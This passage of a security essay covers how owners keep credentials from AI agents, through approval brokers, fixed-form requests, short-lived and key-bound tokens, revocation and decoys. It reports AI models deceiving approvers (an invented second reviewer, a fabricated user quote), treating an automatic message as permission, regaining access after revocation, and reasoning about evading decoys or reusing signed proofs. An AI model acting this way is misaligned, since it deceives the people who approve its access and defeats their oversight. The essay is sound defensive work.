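Recent experiments have measured how often persuasion succeeds, though on other tasks. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), 1,242 people took an online quiz while a chat partner, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for succeeding. People followed Claude's suggestion about 68% of the time and the humans' about 60%. Claude was also more persuasive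 than the humans when steering people towards wrong answers, which reduced their earnings.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that training a model for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive. The training also made the model's claims less accurate, so an approver should not take a detailed, factual-sounding case as a sign of honesty.

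Phishing studies bear more directly on whether people will give up credentials, because they measure what people do rather than what they think. Heiding and colleagues tested 101 people in late 2024. Of those sent ordinary phishing emails, 12% clicked a link, compared with 54% of those sent emails that AI had researched and written without human help. Emails by human experts also got 54%. Each group had only about 25 people, so the 54% for AI could easily be off by 15 or 20 points in either direction. In 2025, Reuters and Heiding tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked.

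Clicking is a much smaller concession than giving up a password or granting a new permission, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often an administrator would hand over access. The models tested were also much weaker than today's. An owner can reasonably conclude that a model writes at least as persuasively as a capable human fraudster, and that some employees will comply with a fraudster's first message.

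### Approval without scrutiny

A model may not need to persuade anyone if nobody reads the request. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reader would accept too, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But people tend to stop reading prompts when nearly all of them are acceptable. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and a developer sees 200 a day, the developer will see a harmful one about every 50 working days.

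Many people eventually stop answering approval prompts. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had moved from checking each step to monitoring the overall work. Monitoring suits a task-driven model that makes visible mistakes, but it is a poor defence against an adversarial model whose harmful step takes one second.

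An attacker can deliberately wear down an approver with repeated requests. In 2022, someone who had obtained an Uber contractor's password kept sending login requests to the contractor's phone until the contractor accepted one. A broker can prevent this by blocking further requests after two or three denials and alerting someone other than the approver.

Reducing the number of permission prompts also helps, by giving people more time to check each one. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in its internal use, because commands that can't leave the sandbox don't need approval. If someone has 20 minutes a day for approvals, a cut from 200 prompts to 32 would raise the time for each from 6 seconds to about 38.

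### Two approvers

Requiring a second approver helps less if the same story can fool both people, just as a second technical layer helps less if it shares the first one's weakness. Suppose each approver wrongly accepts 20% of harmful requests. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 4% of harmful requests, but if half of each person's mistakes come from stories good enough to fool anyone, both accept about 11%.

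The approvers must also be different people. Mythos 5 invented a second reviewer because an independent endorsement is persuasive. An owner can prevent this by accepting approvals only from named employees who sign with their own hardware keys. The agent should not choose which employees to ask, or it will learn which ones tend to approve. Neither approver should see the other's answer before giving their own, since each may assume the other has read the request properly.

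The theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 shows how several approvals can fail together. Moving the money required several people to sign with keys kept in hardware devices. The attackers, whom the FBI identified as North Korean, had tampered with the web page on which the signers viewed transactions, so it displayed a routine transfer while the devices signed a different transaction. No key leaked, and the extra signers added little protection because they all relied on the same page.

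### A channel the model cannot write to

The broker can prevent a false display by sending the request to the approver through a channel the agent can't alter, such as a separate device. The protocol by Yu and colleagues works this way, and its signature covers the exact operation. The device still has to show the operation in terms a person can understand. If it shows only a hash, the approver has to trust some other screen to learn what the operation does.

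The answer also has to return by a protected route. Claude Fable 5.1's invented quote from a user worked as an approval only because a piece of text could count as one. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure in simulations. The model asked for permission in 82% of runs and always got the same automatic message, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs, it treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. The researchers had chosen these 10 scenarios for their high rates of bad behaviour, and the model often suspected it was in a simulation, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary work. Whatever the rate, the broker should check for a signed approval itself and never ask the agent whether it has one.

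A protected channel doesn't keep the model from talking to the approver elsewhere. The model can post in Slack that a prompt is about to appear and that the release will fail unless somebody accepts it. The owner could forbid the agent to contact its approvers, but on a small team they are usually the same people the agent has to talk to for its work. The approver can at least confirm unusual requests by phone or face to face with the person who assigned the task.

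### Requests in a fixed form

If the agent writes the text that the approver reads, it can argue, flatter, or bury the important part. In *Bypassing AI Agent Defenses with Lies-in-the-Loop* (2025), the security company Checkmarx used hidden instructions to make a coding agent surround a dangerous command with so much harmless text that the user might approve the command without seeing it.

A broker can instead fill in a fixed form from its own records. For a grant, the form might state who assigned the task, what the agent could do before and after, when the permission expires, and how often someone has already refused it. The form leaves out the agent's explanation, as Hartman's broker does. Without it, some legitimate requests will look strange, and the approver will have to get the reason from a person or a ticket that a person wrote.

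Anthropic applied the same idea in Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with a classifier. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue its case. The classifier can still misjudge what a user wanted, and in a test on 52 real examples of Claude doing more than its user had authorised, it missed 17%.

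Fixed forms work best for small actions with clear effects, such as granting access to one repository until Friday. A form can't summarise 600 lines of code, and reading the code means reading what the model wrote. In the AISI incident, an accurate form would have shown the maintainer that a new contributor was proposing a bug fix, which he already knew. The stranger learned much more by running the code in a container.

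These measures take time and effort, so they are practical only for infrequent approvals. A company might widen a broker's rules twice a month, so it can require two approvers, a separate device and a day's delay each time. It can't do that for 32 prompts a day per developer, where limiting what any single approval can do will help more.

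## Whether a loss can be ended

If an agent obtains a credential despite every protection, the owner needs to take the access back. A loss is recoverable if the owner can return the holder's power to what it was before the leak. An agent with a copy of the token can make any request in *P*, the set that the service accepts. Before the leak, it could make only the requests in *P* ∩ *B*, which the broker will also send. The owner has recovered when the agent is again limited to *P* ∩ *B* or a subset of it.

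Recovery here means ending access, not repairing damage. An owner might restore a deleted branch from a backup while the stolen token still works, or cancel the token and never get the branch back.

### Expiry, rotation and revocation

An expiry date ends access even if nobody notices the leak, as long as the service checks the date on every request and the holder can't get another token. GitHub's installation tokens, which automated integrations called GitHub Apps use, expire after one hour, but its personal access tokens can have no expiry date. According to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*, GitHub cancels personal tokens that nobody has used for a year, so a thief could keep a stolen one valid by using it occasionally.

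Rotation means replacing a secret with a new one. It ends a leak only if the service stops accepting the old secret, which may not happen automatically. A GitHub App can have up to 25 private keys at once, so that its owner can change keys without downtime. These keys never expire, and the owner has to delete the old ones. The owner also has to close the path through which the old secret leaked, or the new one will leak too. Rotation can be worthwhile even without a known leak, because it restarts the count of bits lost through side channels. Kenney and colleagues conclude that owners still need rotation when a vault holds their credentials, but they did not measure how quickly their own vault rotates a secret.

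Revocation means telling the issuer to cancel a credential before it expires. Its effect depends on how the service checks tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two common designs. Some tokens are self-contained, so the service can check their permissions and expiry date without contacting the issuer. Unless the issuer has another way to alert the service, these tokens keep working after cancellation until they expire. Other tokens only point to a record that the issuer keeps. The service looks up this record at each request, so a cancellation takes effect at the next one, though it may reach some servers later than others. Hartman accepts that there will always be a delay at services that store earlier decisions, and relies mainly on very short lifetimes.

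Many systems issue a short-lived access token together with a refresh token that can obtain more of them. The standard requires issuers to support cancelling refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens, so an access token may still work after its refresh token is cancelled. The issuer also sends the same success reply for a token it doesn't recognize as for one it has just cancelled, so an owner who submits the wrong string may think the problem is solved. Owners should check that the service now rejects the old token.

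Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote the standard mainly for applications that no longer need a token, for example because the user has logged out, and did not intend it as a defence against theft. Two newer IETF drafts are closer to what an owner needs after a leak. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that cancels all of a user's tokens, and *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes revocation that spreads in real time through a chain of delegated access.

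If a token has time *T* left before it expires, and the owner takes time *D* to discover the leak and make a cancellation effective, the holder has access for

min(*T*, *D*).

If an owner takes three hours to revoke a token, an agent making one request per second can make 10,800 requests with a 90-day token. A ten-minute token limits it to 600, because the token expires before the owner revokes it. Revocation therefore matters most for long-lived credentials, while short lifetimes protect an owner who is slow to notice a loss.

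### Ten minutes at machine speed

A ten-minute token lifetime limits a person much more than it limits an agent. A person who steals a token for the repository and makes one request every 30 seconds, reading each reply before deciding what to do next, can make 20 requests before the token expires. An agent that makes one request per second can make 600. To hold the agent to 20, the owner would have to cut the lifetime to 20 seconds, which would interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

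| Action, if the token permits it | Requests | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a branch or register a new key | 1 | 30 seconds | 1 second |
| Read 20 private files one at a time | 20 | 10 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Read 600 private files one at a time | 600 | 5 hours | 10 minutes |
| Read 5,000 private files one at a time | 5,000 | 42 hours | 83 minutes |

The ten-minute limit stops the person from reading 600 files, but the agent can still read them all in that time. Both can still delete a branch. Even the last row is not very reassuring, because git can copy a whole repository with its history in one operation.

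An agent could also send requests much faster than one per second. GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* allows each installation at least 5,000 requests an hour and generally permits 900 simple reads a minute at one endpoint (one address in the interface). If GitHub answers quickly enough, an agent could make 5,000 reads in less than six minutes. GitHub limits requests that create content, such as issues and comments, to about 80 a minute and 500 an hour, but an agent could still reach the hourly limit before a ten-minute token expired.

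The useful measure of a token's risk is the worst outcome its holder can cause before it expires. If the holder can make *N* requests and none can do more than *h* units of harm, the total harm is at most *N* × *h*. A shorter lifetime reduces *N*, and narrower permissions reduce *h*. When one request can do unacceptable harm, the owner has to reduce *h*, because any working token allows at least one request.

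Expiry also does little to limit an agent that can ask for another token. Hartman's tokens can't be renewed, but an agent can prove its identity again and request a new one. If the broker approves automatically, an agent working for four hours can use 24 ten-minute tokens and make 14,400 requests. An owner who wants to limit the agent to 100 requests has to count them across all its tokens.

### Holding nothing or holding a short-lived token

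Hartman's draft, CB4A, covers both the proxy that adds the real credential to each request and the short-lived token that the broker creates for the agent to use directly. It is an individual proposal rather than an adopted standard, and its stated expiry date, 30 September 2026, has passed.

| | Agent has no service credential | Agent has a short-lived token |
|---|---|---|
| How the owner ends access | Changes the proxy's rules | Waits for expiry or relies on the service to cancel the token |
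| Who can count requests | The proxy | The service |
| Use of a copy elsewhere | No copy to use | Possible until expiry, unless the token also needs a private key |
| Effect if the broker fails | All requests stop | Existing tokens keep working |
| Added delay | On every request | When the agent gets a token |
| Services it works with | Any, if the proxy understands the requests | Those that issue short-lived tokens |

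Hartman prefers the short-lived token because a proxy can become a bottleneck and has to understand every service's request format. He keeps the proxy for high-security systems and for services that can't issue or check suitable tokens. Posta, in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, argues that most companies should use the proxy first. His company sells one, but his main objection to the token is sound, because even a short-lived token is a reusable secret in the memory of software that its owner doesn't fully trust.

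Recovery is another reason to prefer the proxy. With a proxy, the owner can cut off an agent without GitHub's help, and the agent has no copy of the credential that might still work elsewhere. With a short-lived token, the owner depends on GitHub to stop accepting it. GitHub's public service for reporting leaked tokens doesn't list installation tokens among the types it supports. Anyone who has an installation token can ask GitHub to cancel it, so a broker must keep a copy of each token it issues to be able to cancel it later.

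The proxy's disadvantage is that the broker has to handle long-lived credentials constantly. A broker that creates short-lived tokens also needs those credentials, but only briefly, and Hartman requires it to erase them from memory after each use. He cites the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for AI services, as an example of the danger of collecting credentials in one place. He says the wider campaign took an estimated 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials. After a break-in at either kind of broker, the owner has to replace every credential the broker could reach, which may take far longer than replacing one agent's token.

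Hartman also describes a last resort for old services, in which the agent receives the long-lived credential itself and the broker schedules its revocation. He advises against this for new systems, because a failed revocation leaves the agent with a credential that may work indefinitely.

### Tying a token to a key

CB4A's sender-constrained tokens work only with a private key. They use a method called DPoP, which Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) define in the internet standard RFC 9449, *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*.

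1. The client (the program that will use the token) sends the issuer a public key and proves that it has the private half. The issuer ties the token to that public key.
2. For each request, the client signs a proof that includes the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
3. The service verifies the signature, compares the proof with the request, and confirms that the key matches the token.
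4. The service rejects old proofs. It can also remember identifiers and reject any that it has already seen.

The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so DPoP places no limit on what an agent pushes to a branch.

Another internet standard, RFC 8705, *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, uses certificates instead. The client presents a certificate when it opens the encrypted connection, and the service compares it with the one tied to the token. The service must be set up in advance to ask for a certificate, because the token arrives only after the connection is open. If another machine handles the encryption in front of the service, that machine must pass on the certificate's details securely. The operator has to choose how, because the standard doesn't specify a method.

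Both standards depend on the service doing these checks. A service that ignores the key treats the token as an ordinary bearer token. Posta writes that GitHub's personal tokens and most tokens for commercial online services have no such check.

### When the model controls the key's machine

Fett and colleagues warn that DPoP no longer guarantees security once an adversary can run code in the client's environment. For a web application, that means somebody has broken in, but an agent runs code there as part of its job.

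Hardware can stop the model from copying the private key, but not from using it to sign requests. The model may also be able to save proofs for later. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who creates future-dated proofs on a bank computer, then uses them on another machine, beyond the bank's audit controls. A device that signs ten proofs per second could produce 6,000 in ten minutes, enough to make a request about every 22 minutes for the life of a 90-day token.

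A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value from the service. Short token lifetimes also help, because each proof contains a hash of one token and doesn't work with the next. Neither measure stops the model from getting signatures for requests it makes now.

In CB4A, the agent generates the key pair, so a model could also give an outsider the key and the token, and the outsider would then pass all of the service's checks.

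Replacing a stolen key doesn't necessarily end a thief's access. Campbell and colleagues note that a client can't use its old tokens after changing its certificate. But a thief who copied the old certificate, its private key and a matching token can keep using them until the token expires or the issuer cancels it.

Sender constraint is more useful when the broker keeps the private key on a separate machine, because the agent then can't use a token that leaks through a service's reply or the broker's logs.

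### What remains after revocation

Cancelling a token stops future requests that depend on it but doesn't retrieve data the agent has already copied. If the agent copied the private repository, the owner should search the current files and old versions for passwords and keys, and replace each one.

Access that the agent created with the token, such as a deploy key, may also remain after the token is cancelled. A deploy key is an SSH key that gives access to one repository. According to GitHub's *Managing deploy keys*, these keys are read-only by default but can have write access, and they don't expire. They also exist outside any user's account, according to GitHub's *Repository deploy keys are controlled by enterprise and organization policy* (2024), which makes them hard to track. A tool that cancels all of one user's tokens could therefore miss them. GitHub turned deploy keys off by default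 for new organisations in 2024 but left them on for existing ones. An owner can look for leftover access by comparing the current keys, members and automated jobs with a list from before the leak, stored where the agent couldn't change it.

A GitHub App signs its requests for installation tokens with a private key, so anyone with a copy of the key can get a new one-hour token whenever the last one expires. To stop this, the owner has to delete the key at GitHub, and should do so before cancelling the tokens, or the holder can replace them immediately. Deleting an app's only key requires creating another first, and the owner should keep the new one away from any machine that the agent may still control. GitHub suggests a vault that signs with the key but never releases it. That makes recovery easier, since an agent that loses access to the vault has no copy of the key.

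The agent also keeps whatever it has learned about the system, such as which requests raise alarms or where the broker has a flaw. Replacing every credential doesn't remove this knowledge. The agents at OpenAI got back in after the company revoked their credentials.

Unlike an employer who dismisses a dishonest employee, an owner can delete what the agent learned, because a model doesn't normally remember a run after its context and notes are gone. But the owner has to find all the notes, including any the agent left in shared systems. If a developer later trains a model on records of the run, that model could learn some of the same information.

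### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential can help an owner notice a theft sooner. Hartman suggests adding tokens that nobody should use to the credential store. Any access to one raises an alarm and ends the agent's session. Since no legitimate task needs a decoy, false alarms should be rarer than with a system that looks for unusual behaviour.

Decoys are more convincing in the broker's store, where real credentials surround them, than in the sandbox. If the broker keeps every real credential out of the sandbox, a model that understands the design has good reason to distrust a token it finds there. In a store with ten real credentials and ten decoys that look the same, a model that tries three at random has about an 11% chance of avoiding all the decoys. But a model that wants access to one repository will choose by label, so the decoys need plausible labels. A model that can watch the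 broker's traffic may also recognize the decoys, because the broker never uses them.

A model that suspects decoys but can't identify them may leave all the credentials alone. Let *b* be the probability that a credential is a decoy, *G* what the model gains from a real one, and *C* what it loses if it triggers the alarm. Using the credential is worthwhile for the model only if

(1 − *b*) *G* > *b* *C*, or equivalently *b* < *G* / (*G* + *C*).

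If getting caught is nine times as bad for the model as getting a real credential is good, a 10% chance that a credential is a decoy is enough to deter it. An owner who wants deterrence can therefore tell agents that decoys exist, as long as the agents can't find out which credentials are decoys.

The absence of an alarm is less informative if the model suspects that some credentials are decoys. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has got into the store and is looking for credentials to use. If such a model would trigger a decoy 90% of the time, a period without alarms lowers that chance to about 1%. If the model is wary and would trigger one only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9%. The decoys may still be deterring the model, but the owner can't tell whether it is waiting for a safer opportunity. A task-driven model that takes any credential it finds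 is much easier to catch, so an alarm alone doesn't show that a model is adversarial.

Suspecting a test could also make a model bolder. Mythos 5 kept attacking a real software project after persuading itself that the maintainer was part of an exercise. A model that believes a decoy is a harmless part of a test might use it freely. That would trigger the alarm but wouldn't show how the model would behave with real credentials.

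After an alarm, the owner should end the session. If the model reached a decoy in the broker's store, the owner should also replace all the real credentials next to it, including any that show no sign of use, because the model may have copied them.
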